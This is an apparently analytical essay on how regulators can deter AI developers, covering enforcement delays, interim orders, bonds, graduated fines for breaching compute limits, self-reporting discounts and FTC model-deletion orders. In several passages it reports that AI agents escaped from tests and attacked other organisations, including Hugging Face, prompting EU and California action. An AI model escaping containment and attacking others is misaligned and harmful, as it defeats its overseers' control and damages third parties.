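A 2025 European Commission study, cited by the financial news site PYMNTS, found that decisions prohibiting a company's conduct took 45 months on average, and decisions accepting a company's promises to change took 26 months. *An Empirical Assessment of the European Commission's Cartel Prosecutions, 2010–2019* found that cartel investigations that ended in 2017–2019 took 5.5 years on average. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported that in the 2021 financial year it took an average of 22.8 months from opening an investigation to filing its first action. None of these averages includes appeals.

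AI models change much faster. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months apart. Anthropic released the third and fourth generations of Claude 14 months apart, with several improved versions in between. At that pace, an average European prohibition decision takes about as long as three generations of Claude. The Commission fined Google over shopping results in the same month that Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. ChatGPT was almost two years old when the courts finally decided the case.

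A company can partly choose how long a case lasts. When it appeals against a Commission fine, it can provide a bank guarantee instead of paying, and interest runs at the European Central Bank's main rate plus 1.5 percentage points. At 4 percent interest and a 20 percent discount rate, each year of delay on a $2.1 billion fine saves the company about $280 million. A year of legal work costs far less, so the company has a reason to appeal even if it expects to lose.

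Delay also tends to come with a lower probability of a penalty, p. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations* (2021) reports that investigations by busier SEC offices take longer and are less likely to end in enforcement. A developer that expects a long delay should therefore expect a lower p.

### The first AI cases

The Commission gained the power to fine AI developers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

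In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. If it opens them in January 2027 and takes the average 45 months, it will decide in October 2030, more than four years after the attack on Hugging Face. Any appeal would add to the delay.

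An appeal seems likely, because some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answers that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a developer may have as little as 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in at most 50 pages. But the Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and time in court doesn't count. Once the fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. These limits allow a case to proceed slowly and do little to speed it up.

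California moved faster, suing OpenAI on 16 November, 128 days after the intrusion began on 11 July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state had served a subpoena on 30 September, 47 days before it sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the company's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

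Even when a lawsuit is filed quickly, payment can take years. California sued Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic mesh implants in May 2016, and the company's last appeal failed in February 2023. If the case against OpenAI takes as long, OpenAI will pay in 2033, about seven years after the attack.

### Research on swift punishment

Researchers have studied the speed of punishment much less than its certainty or severity. In *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, Dušek and Traxler (2024) surveyed crime scholars and found that 48 percent thought speed played a major role in deterrence, while 35 percent knew of no evidence about it.

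They then tested the question with speed cameras in Říčany, a town near Prague. Some drivers received their tickets within days and others after as long as three months, partly because of a backlog and partly because the researchers randomised the order in which officials processed tickets. Drivers became 34 to 44 percent less likely to speed after a ticket, and those with late tickets slowed down just as much. But when a ticket went out four or more weeks late, the share of drivers who paid on time fell by 7 to 9 percent, perhaps because a late ticket suggested that the authority would be slow to chase them.

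The fines were about $40 and the delays were short, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of a billion-dollar fine seven years away. One finding still applies to AI developers. A ticket can change a driver's behaviour only after it arrives, so when the authority is slow, the same improvement comes later. A developer that releases several models a year may release several of them before its first penalty.

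*Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, 2021) tested delay in a laboratory card game. Players could cheat to win 10 points instead of an expected 4.2, with a 25 percent chance of a fine and a one-round suspension. The researchers delayed the news of whether a player had been caught, the punishment, both or neither. Players cheated least when there was no delay, or when both the news and the punishment came late. The paper attributes the second result, which discounting cannot explain, to the dread of not knowing whether one has been caught.

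A company may feel some of that dread. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) argues that an SEC investigation that stays open for years can have significant regulatory effects even if the agency never brings a case. An open investigation might similarly worry a developer's investors or customers. But the delays in the experiment lasted only two rounds of a game. A board that expects to win the race soon also has less to dread.

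Delay would weaken deterrence further if a developer's leaders have present bias, which means they give extra weight to the present beyond ordinary discounting. If they count everything in the future at 70 percent of its discounted value, the present value of a fine due in seven years falls from $279 million to $195 million. Companies show signs of present bias. In a survey of American financial executives that John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published in 2005, 78 percent said they would give up long-term value to keep earnings smooth. These executives mostly worked for listed companies that report every quarter, and a founder who owns a large stake in a private developer faces less of that pressure. A manager who expects to be gone within seven years can also leave the fine to a successor.

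Deterrence may also wear off between cases. *Short memories?*, a study of insiders who leak company information, found that SEC enforcement reduced leaks immediately and that tougher sanctions changed behaviour for about 24 months. If developers forget as quickly, a regulator that takes 45 months over each case needs to run several cases at once to keep deterring them.

### Interim orders

A regulator can shorten the delay by acting before it finishes the case. The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures even before it opens proceedings, if the matter is urgent and the evidence on its face shows an infringement. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. An order that held back a model for two months would cancel a two-month lead almost at once, which no later fine could do.

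The Commission has a similar power in competition cases but has rarely used it. In 2019, four months after opening a case against the chip maker Broadcom, it ordered the company to stop enforcing certain contract terms. That was its first interim order in 18 years.

An order based on early evidence will sometimes target a company that did nothing wrong. *The Curious Case of the European Commission's Missing Jurisprudence* (2025) found that over two decades the Commission closed 20 percent of its abuse-of-dominance investigations without a finding, about half of them for lack of evidence. Decisions that reach the end of the process can also be wrong. *Mapping Reversals* (Schrepel, 2025) found that the EU's courts at least partly overruled 27 percent of the competition decisions they reviewed from Margrethe Vestager's time as commissioner.

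In the earlier example, a two-month halt costs a developer $2 billion in sales. If its rivals keep working, it also loses a lead worth at least $7 billion. A halt could therefore cost a compliant developer more than four times the largest European fine for a company with $70 billion in sales. A private company that asks an American federal court for a similar order usually has to post security to compensate the defendant if the order proves wrongful, but the federal government does not.

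The cost is much lower if the order ends as soon as the developer produces its test records. A developer that ran the test could produce them within days, while one that skipped it would have to run it first. This works for rules about documents and tests but is less useful when the dispute is over whether a test was good enough.

### Interest from the date of the breach

Interest can offset part of the delay by making a late fine larger. In the EU, interest on a fine starts only when payment falls due after the decision, so none builds up during the investigation. Suppose the decision comes four years after the breach and an appeal takes three more. At a discount rate of 20 percent a year, a $1 billion fine paid after those seven years has a present value of $279 million at the time of the breach. Interest at 4 percent from the decision raises that to $314 million, and interest from the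 day of the breach raises it to $367 million. The SEC already charges interest from around the time of the violation when it makes companies hand over illegal profits, though at an ordinary rate.

The interest rate on the fine would have to equal the company's discount rate, here 20 percent, to offset discounting completely. Offsetting the belief about the race as well would take a rate of 50 percent a year, which multiplies a fine by 17 over seven years. A court would probably treat most of that increase as an additional fine and apply the constitutional limits on excessive fines.

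Interest on late fines costs nothing to a developer that is never fined, but it raises the expected loss of compliant developers that a regulator might fine by mistake. If a compliant developer has a 5 percent chance of being wrongly fined $500 million, its expected loss in today's money is $7 million when the fine comes seven years late without interest, and the full $25 million with interest at 20 percent. The developer also has a reason to settle a case it could win, because interest accumulates during litigation. A legislature could reduce this problem by stopping the interest during delays that the regulator causes.

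Companies that pay a fine and later get it overturned also need interest to make up for the delay. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission owes interest on fines it has to repay, at the European Central Bank's rate plus 3.5 percentage points. That would not fully compensate a startup that could have earned 20 percent on the money.

### Bonds posted before training

A bond moves the payment ahead of any violation. The developer deposits money before it trains a model, and the regulator returns the money with interest once satisfied that the developer followed the rules. Lawmakers use bonds for other risks that remain after a company has lost interest in them. Since 1977, American law has required coal companies to post bonds before surface mining, and regulators release the money as the companies restore the land.

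A developer that posts a bond in advance still discounts the penalty, because the refund it loses by breaking the rules would have come later. But it wants the case to end so that it can get its refund, whereas a developer facing a fine benefits from delay. The regulator also already holds the money, so it can keep it even if the developer has gone bankrupt or become too powerful to fine.

A bond costs every compliant developer money. If a $500 million bond earns 4 percent and the developer could have earned 20 percent, the bond costs it $80 million a year, nearly as much as the $100 million it would gain by skipping the test. A $28 billion bond, enough to offset the smallest estimate of the value of a two-month lead when p is 0.25, would cost about $4.5 billion a year and exclude all but the richest companies. A bank or insurer could post the bond for a fee, but it would probably want collateral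 from a startup that might not be able to repay it.

Coal regulators let the financially strongest companies avoid this expense by guaranteeing their own bonds. When three of the largest, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, states held more than $2 billion of these guarantees with no collateral behind them.

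## Graduated penalties for exceeding a compute limit

The fines and bonds discussed so far apply to a developer that either runs a required test or skips it. A company can exceed a limit on training compute by a little or a lot, so the penalty should keep companies under the limit and also give a company already 10 percent over it a reason not to go to ten times the limit.

### Marginal deterrence

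Economists call this second effect marginal deterrence. The classic account is *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published in 1970). Stigler wrote that if the law cuts off a thief's hand for stealing $5, the thief might as well steal $5,000. Becker's cheapest policy, a very high fine with a low chance of detection, has this problem when the same fine applies to every offence.

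Stigler's remedy is to make the expected penalty rise with the expected gain, so that a larger offence never brings a larger profit. For a small breach (1) and a larger one (2), the condition is

p₂S₂ − p₁S₁ > G₂ − G₁.

If a smaller and a larger breach of the compute limit are equally likely to be penalized, the increase in the fine multiplied by the probability of a penalty must exceed the increase in the developer's gain to deter the larger breach.

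The expected penalty can also rise because the authorities catch larger offences more often. Shavell's *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) finds that the best schedule of sanctions depends on how the authorities look for offences. If general enforcement catches every kind of offence at the same rate, sanctions should rise steeply with harm, to steer people who will offend anyway towards less harmful acts. If the authorities can target particular acts, the best sanctions are the same for all acts.

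Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png, economists writing in the 1990s, concluded that the law should permit some very minor harmful acts. For a compute limit, this would mean tolerating overruns of perhaps a few percent. Companies would soon treat the top of the tolerance band as the real limit, so the regulator would have to set the official limit a little below the one it wants.

### Thresholds that trigger duties, and limits

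The compute thresholds now in force trigger duties for developers but do not limit how much compute they can use for training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's, according to Mondaq. A company can train a model with 10^27 FLOP without breaking any of these laws if it carries out the duties.

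Actual limits on compute exist only in proposals. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would use licences, export controls and the chips themselves to prevent training runs above a critical size. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would reportedly give the state some power over developers' computing resources, but this is not a fixed limit.

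The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI campaigns against building superintelligence. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the state laws. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. National law would apply these limits to companies.

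Sanders and Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set its rules, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A company that violated the ban or the pause, or attempted to, would face the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution and the loss of its charter, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

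A company that has broken the pause by a small margin already faces dissolution, so, much like Stigler's thief, it has no reason to stop there based on the company's penalty alone. The bill's other penalties allow some gradation. Prison terms for individuals can run up to 20 years, so judges can vary them. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies could also forfeit assets associated with a violation, and those assets would probably be worth more after a larger violation.

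The sponsors could reply that there is no minor version of superintelligence, and that a schedule of fines would let companies work out the cost of a small breach. This argument is good when applied to the permanent ban but weaker when applied to the pause, because a company could break the pause with a model only slightly beyond what the rules allow.

### A schedule for three breaches

Setting a schedule of penalties requires an estimate of how much a company gains from extra compute. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have historically cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. A company that trains at three times the limit therefore gains a lead of roughly a year over compliant rivals. By the same calculation, training at 1.1 times the limit gives a lead of about one month, and training at ten times the limit gives about 25 months.

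Suppose each month of lead is worth $100 million, far below the earlier estimates. The gains from using 1.1, 3 and 10 times the limit are then about $0.1 billion, $1.2 billion and $2.5 billion. With p at 0.25, the fine for the smallest breach must exceed $0.4 billion. Going from 1.1 to 3 times the limit adds $1.1 billion to the gain, so the fine must rise by more than $4.4 billion. Going from 3 to 10 times adds $1.3 billion, so the fine must rise by more than $5.2 billion. A higher value for each month of lead would raise every fine in proportion.

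A schedule with only three fixed steps would fail between them. If every run from 1.1 to just under 3 times the limit drew the same fine, a company would train at 2.9 times. A formula avoids this. Let the fine be $5 billion for each tripling of compute above the limit, counted in proportion:

S = $5 billion × log(C/L) ÷ log 3,

where C is the compute used and L is the limit. Each tripling adds $1.25 billion to the expected fine and $1.2 billion to the gain, so stopping is always better than going on.

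The table compares this formula with other kinds of fine. The daily fines are calculated for a company whose chips take 30 days to use an amount of compute equal to the limit, except in the last row, where the company has ten times as many chips. The middle columns give the expected penalty in billions of dollars.

| Fine | 1.1 times the limit | 3 times | 10 times | Best choice at the start | Best choice after reaching 1.1 times by accident |
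|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Gain from the breach) | 0.10 | 1.20 | 2.50 | | |
| Flat, $0.5 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | Go to 10 times | Go to 10 times |
| Flat, $10.5 billion | 2.63 | 2.63 | 2.63 | Comply | Go to 10 times |
| $5 billion per tripling | 0.11 | 1.25 | 2.62 | Comply | Stop |
| $5 billion per limit's worth of excess compute | 0.13 | 2.50 | 11.25 | Comply | Stop |
| $170 million per day over the limit | 0.13 | 2.55 | 11.48 | Comply | Stop |
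| The same daily fine, ten times as many chips | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1.15 | Go to 10 times | Go to 10 times |

The flat fine of $10.5 billion deters any company that is deciding whether to break the limit. But a company that has exceeded the limit by a tenth because it miscounted expects to lose $2.63 billion whether or not it continues, and can gain another $2.4 billion by continuing. Raising the flat fine to $100 billion would not remove the incentive to continue. A company that exceeded the limit on purpose because it expected to escape detection has the same incentive.

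A fine per unit of excess compute is easy to explain and rises at every step. But the fine is the same for each unit, even though the tenth unit adds much less lead than the first. A rate high enough to deter the smallest breach produces a fine of $45 billion for the largest, more than four times what is needed. If the legislature chose a rate that just deters the largest breach, about $1.2 billion per unit, the expected fine for the smallest would be only $29 million, against a gain of $100 million.

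A company can reduce a daily fine by training faster. With ten times as many chips, it finishes the same run in a tenth of the time and pays a tenth of the fine, although it also gets its model sooner. The rates under debate are far too low to deter a breach. According to PYMNTS, RAISE Act 2.0 would fine a first violation up to $1 million a day, so the 270 days in the example would cost up to $270 million. A legislature could improve the daily fine by counting every day until the company reports the breach instead of every day of training.

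So far p has been 0.25 for every breach, but larger runs are probably easier to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 AI chips is easy to locate, one with 1,000 is an uncertain case, and one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. If p were 0.1 for the smallest breach, 0.25 for the middle one and 0.5 for the largest, the fines would have to exceed $1 billion, $4.8 billion and $5 billion. The fine for the largest breach would need to be only slightly higher than the fine for the middle one because the chance of being caught doubles.

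### Errors in measuring compute

A regulator must measure compute to set a fine that varies with it, and people disagree about what to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes a dispute over whether a threshold should cover only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, or also later improvements and the running of the finished model. New York counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and material modifications along with the original training, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

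A compute limit also has to define an operation. Chips can calculate with numbers of 8, 16 or 32 bits, and shorter numbers allow more operations per second. The MIRI draft uses the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A company that does 10^24 operations with 8-bit numbers therefore can't count them as only half that number.

An investigator without the company's records would have to estimate compute from the number of chips, the length of the run and the share of the chips' capacity in use. If that share could be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of two. If errors of this size led the regulator to mistake a fifth of the breaches at 3 times the limit for breaches at 10 times, and a fifth of those at 10 times for breaches at 3, the expected fine would be $1.5 billion at 3 times the limit and $2.35 billion at 10 times.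 The difference of about $0.8 billion is less than the extra gain of $1.3 billion, so a company that had reached 3 times the limit would go on to 10. To deter it, the gap between the two fines would have to grow from $5.2 billion to about $8.7 billion.

Better records are a cheaper remedy than larger fines. A law could require developers to log their chip use and let the regulator assume that unlogged chips ran at full capacity.

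### Split runs and better algorithms

A company could also divide one large run into several smaller ones. Suppose it trains a model at 1.1 times the limit, then continues training the same model in two further runs of the same size. The model has now received 3.3 times the limit, and its lead is worth about $1.3 billion. If the law fines each run separately, the expected fines total about $0.33 billion, compared with $1.36 billion for a single run of 3.3 times the limit. Splitting raises the chance of at least one penalty, which by a formula Stigler gives for repeated offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or 58 percent for three runs at a p of 0.25. But each penalty is so much smaller that the company still profits. If each run stayed just below the limit, there would be no fine. The fine therefore has to depend on all the compute used to train a model, as New York's definition does.

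The company could instead split a run across many small sites. The MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, without monitoring. Such a set cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A hundred sets could in theory reach it in about a week, so the draft treats chips that work together over a network as a single cluster.

Better algorithms are a harder problem, because they let a company gain without breaking the limit. If algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, a training run at the limit two years from now would match a run at nine times the limit today. Scher and colleagues propose also restricting research on algorithms, which they concede is controversial and normally a bad idea. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes letting an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve.

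Lowering the limit makes it harder to enforce. If a limit of 10^24 FLOP fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach 10^22 after a little more than four years. Sixteen H100 chips can do that much computation in a week, and inspectors would have little chance of finding them. As the limit falls, the probability of detection, p, falls with it, so every fine in the schedule has to rise to keep the expected penalty the same.

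A moving limit also affects the choice of formula. If the fine is $5 billion for each 10^24 FLOP of excess, a developer that uses three times the limit pays $10 billion when the limit is 10^24 FLOP. Once the limit falls to 10^23, using three times the limit costs only $1 billion, though it still gives the developer a year's lead. A fine based on multiples of the current limit would be the same in both cases.

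### When a cap leaves no room for steps

The schedule in the example reaches $10.5 billion, far more than the laws described earlier allow. Suppose a compute limit came with the European cap, about $2.1 billion for a company with sales of $70 billion. At a p of 0.25, the expected fine could not exceed $525 million, about the value of a five-month lead. The expected fine could match the gain only up to 1.6 times the limit. Beyond that, using more compute would not increase the fine.

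A legislature could charge less for small breaches, in the spirit of Shavell's argument, to leave room under the cap for heavier penalties on large ones, but that would not be enough here. Even if a breach of 1.1 times the limit carried no penalty, the full $2.1 billion would add only $525 million to the expected cost of going from there to ten times the limit, a step worth $2.4 billion to the developer. Better detection would help more. If on-site inspectors were certain to find every breach, the same cap would offset the value of a 21-month lead, which corresponds to about seven times the limit.

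New York's law shows that a low cap leaves little room to graduate fines. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have set each fine "based on the severity of the violation", according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025). The final law has much lower maximums, so a court can hardly make the fines for trivial and grave violations differ enough to matter to a developer with billions in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions reports that Governor Hochul would have preferred a flat $1 million, which would have removed even the higher maximum for repeat violations.

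### Discounts for reporting a breach

A company that discovers it has gone over the limit must also decide whether to tell anyone. The MIRI draft requires a government that learns of a run over the limit to report and halt it, and the run can resume only with approval. As with safety incidents, the company will report the overrun only if it would lose more by hiding it than by reporting it.

Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how to encourage self-reporting without making the breach more attractive. Anyone who reports an offence pays the expected penalty for hiding it, p × S, or slightly less. In the example, the reported fine would be just under $0.11 billion for 1.1 times the limit, $1.25 billion for 3 times and $2.62 billion for 10 times. At 1.1 times the limit, the company slightly prefers the certain fine to a one in four chance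 of losing $0.43 billion. It still has no reason to break the limit, because the gain is only $0.10 billion.

The regulator saves the cost of investigating companies that confess. For AI, a larger benefit is that the authorities learn about a potentially dangerous model while they can still examine it.

A company might admit to a smaller breach than it committed. Kaplow and Shavell propose reserving the maximum penalty for liars and checking the smallest confessions most often. With a maximum of $10.5 billion in the example, the regulator would investigate 25 percent of the companies that report no breach, 24 percent of those that admit to 1.1 times the limit and 15 percent of those that admit to 3 times. A company that trained at ten times the limit and admitted to 1.1 would pay $0.11 billion and face a 24 percent chance of paying about $10.4 billion more. Its expected penalty would equal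 the $2.62 billion it would pay for a full confession. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the regulator doesn't check a company that admits to the worst breach, because the company has nothing worse to hide, but a real regulator would want to inspect that company's AI model first.

A single maximum penalty for every lie recreates Stigler's problem, since a company that has hidden a small breach faces no greater penalty for hiding a large one. A regulator could keep the penalties graduated by charging four times as much for a hidden breach as for a reported one of the same size. With p at 0.25, the expected fines for hidden breaches would match the original schedule.

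The discount for confessing can be too large or too small. If the regulator charged only $50 million for a reported breach of 1.1 times the limit, companies could break the limit, confess and keep $50 million of the gain. If developers believe that p is 0.1 when the regulator thinks it is 0.25, they expect hiding the small breach to cost them $43 million, and they will not pay $108 million to confess. The discount should also end once an investigation has begun, because by then the company expects to be caught and would confess without it.

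## Deleting models and taking back profits

A fine penalizes a developer for breaking a rule but lets it keep whatever the violation earned. An authority can also take away the gain by ordering the company to surrender its profits (disgorgement) or to delete the models and algorithms it built through unlawful conduct (algorithmic disgorgement). Deletion suits AI in one respect, because nobody has to estimate G in advance. A company that deletes a model loses whatever the model was still worth, whether that was $100 million or $100 billion.

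### The gain that escapes

If the authorities only take back the whole gain, G, when they catch a violation, a company that is caught ends up where it would have been if it had complied, and a company that isn't caught keeps G. If the probability of being caught is p, the expected gain from violating the rule is (1 − p) × G, which is positive unless the authorities catch every violation.

To deter the company, the authorities have to add a fine F that is large enough to cancel what it expects to keep:

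p × F > (1 − p) × G, or F > (1 − p) × G/p.

Becker's condition still requires a total sanction above G/p. The surrendered gain supplies G of that, and the fine must supply the rest. At a p of 0.2, the extra fine must therefore exceed four times the gain.

If an order removes only a share k of the gain G, the fine must exceed G/p − k × G. The table gives the fine needed as a multiple of the gain.

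| Chance of a penalty (p) | Nothing removed | Half the gain removed | All the gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 19.5 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Removing the gain provides most of the deterrence when detection is nearly certain and very little when detection is rare. In the earlier compute-limit example, a company gained $2.5 billion by training at ten times the limit and $0.1 billion by training at 1.1 times. With p at 0.25 and no fine, a company that loses its gain when caught still expects to keep about $1.9 billion from the larger breach and $75 million from the smaller one, so it chooses the larger.

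Surrendering profits usually removes only part of the gain. When the US Supreme Court upheld the SEC's power to take back illegal profits in 2020, it limited the amount to net profits, so a developer that spends more than it earns may have nothing to surrender. Even a profitable developer keeps the lead it won. In the earlier figures, skipping a two-month test gave the company up to $2 billion in extra revenue and a lead worth at least $7 billion. If all the revenue were profit and the company surrendered it, the fine needed to deter it at a p of 0.25 would fall only from $36 billion to $34 billion.

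Deleting a model can cost a company more than the profit it would have made. Suppose a prohibited training run costs $1 billion and would earn the company $1.2 billion after that cost. If the authorities find and delete the model before anyone has paid to use it, the company loses the $1 billion it spent and never makes the profit. It would then break even at a p of about 0.55, without any fine.

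The loss can be larger still when the violation affected only a small part of the model. A developer that avoids $100 million in licence fees by training on data it has no right to use might have to delete a model worth $10 billion. The break-even probability is 1 percent, far below the estimated detection rates for fraud and cartels. Cases like this explain much of deletion's appeal as a deterrent, as well as the complaint that it is excessive.

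### The FTC's deletion orders

The FTC pioneered the remedy in the United States. It relied mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices but generally doesn't let the agency fine a company for a first violation.

| Company | Year | Legal basis | What had to go | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Section 5, deception | Facebook data and any algorithms or equations derived from it | None |
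| Everalbum | 2021 | Section 5, deception | Photos of users who had closed their accounts, and models built on users' uploads | None |
| WW (Weight Watchers) and Kurbo | 2022 | Children's privacy rule | Children's data and algorithms derived from it | $1.5 million |
| Ring | 2023 | Section 5 | Models and algorithms derived from customers' videos | $5.8 million |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Section 5, unfairness, and breach of a 2010 order | Customers' images and algorithms developed from them | None |
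| Avast | 2024 | Section 5 | Browsing data and algorithms derived from it | $16.5 million |

According to Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* (2019), Cambridge Analytica and its partners paid people to take a survey through a Facebook app. Half of the participants at first refused to share their profiles, so the organisers promised that the app would not download names or other identifying information. The app then collected their Facebook user IDs. The survey answers were used to train an algorithm that predicted personality from the pages people had "liked". The company could then score tens of millions of the participants' friends who had not taken the survey. If the company had deleted only the raw data, it would still have had the algorithm.

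The same reasoning applied to Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition for most users without asking them and had used their photos to develop face recognition software, which it sold to businesses. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that an algorithm is a product of the data it learned from, so removing all the data means deleting the algorithm too. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that the order gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with the users' biometric information, and required it to confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

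The Ever app had shut down before the order, but the face recognition company stayed in business afterwards under the name Paravision, according to JOLT Digest.

The FTC first imposed algorithmic disgorgement under the children's privacy rule in its case against Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. That rule allows fines, so the agency could combine deletion with a penalty, the combination supported by the derivation above. But if p was 0.2, the $1.5 million penalty would cover the extra fine only if the gain was below $375,000.

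The Rite Aid case concerned what the system did. The FTC said that the pharmacy chain's face recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters thousands of times, and that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. Rite Aid had to delete the images and algorithms, tell its suppliers to do the same, and stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years. *The Law of Stop* describes destroying a model and prohibiting its use as the law's two tools against a capability that someone has already built.

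None of the first four companies in the table forced a court to rule on deletion. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and never answered the complaint, and the others settled. A frontier developer with billions at stake would probably fight such an order, and nobody knows how a court would decide.

### AMG and the change at the FTC

The FTC lost its main way of recovering money in 2021. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask federal courts for injunctions, and for decades it had also used the section to obtain refunds and take back illegal profits. A court had ordered the payday lender Scott Tucker and his companies to pay $1.27 billion under that section. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Section 13(b) doesn't authorise such payments.

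The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) called that ruling correct but asked Congress to restore the agency's power to seek money, including wrongdoers' profits. The FTC can still seek money under particular laws, such as the children's privacy rule, or when a company breaks an earlier order, as Facebook did before its $5 billion penalty. *AMG* concerned money and did not rule out deletion. A frontier developer that lied about its safety tests for the first time could therefore face an order to delete a model but probably not a federal order to hand over its profits.

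The FTC might not ask for deletion. An official in its privacy division once called the remedy a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement, according to IAPP's *Algorithm disgorgement 'significant part' of FTC's AI enforcement strategy*. In 2025 Andrew Ferguson replaced Lina Khan as chair, and Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* reports that the agency's leaders have since moved away from novel theories under Section 5. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the Trump administration told the agency in its AI Action Plan to review past orders and seek to change or withdraw any that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC did this in December 2025 with an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, according to Ensor and Feldman (2026) in *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*.

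The FTC still makes companies delete data. Its 2025 settlements required the toy maker Apitor to delete children's data it had collected improperly (MyChesCo, *FTC Announces Wide-Ranging Enforcement Actions on Privacy, Consumer Protection, and Anticompetitive Practices*) and the school software company Illuminate Education to delete data it no longer needed (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz). But in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though he said that all options remained open. The agency's settlement with the dating site OkCupid, announced the same day, required neither payment nor deletion (Hughes and Whitford 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

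The OkCupid case ended in deletion anyway. In 2014, OkCupid had given 3 million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai to train face recognition models. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Clarifai told the FTC it had deleted the photos, and told Representative Lori Trahan's office it had deleted any models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. If the models dated from 2014, Clarifai could have used them for more than a decade, and deleting them would have taken back almost none of any profits it had made from them.

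### Newer laws and demands

States have begun to use similar remedies. In October 2026 Governor Hochul signed a New York law that bans a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for users under 18, such as claiming to be a real person. Boston 25 News reports that the state's attorney general can sue violators from 1 January, and that the penalties can include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. Shutting down the chatbot ends future income from it. Destroying data prevents the company from later training on children's conversations, but any model already trained on them remains unless the court's order also covers models.

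In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices it calls risky, according to the Associated Press. Those profits may be hard to find, because the attack began in a test that nobody paid OpenAI to run. OpenAI may instead have gained time and lower costs from weak safeguards. The state has a better chance of recovering profits through its claim that OpenAI misled customers, because a court can at least look for sales that resulted from a false statement.

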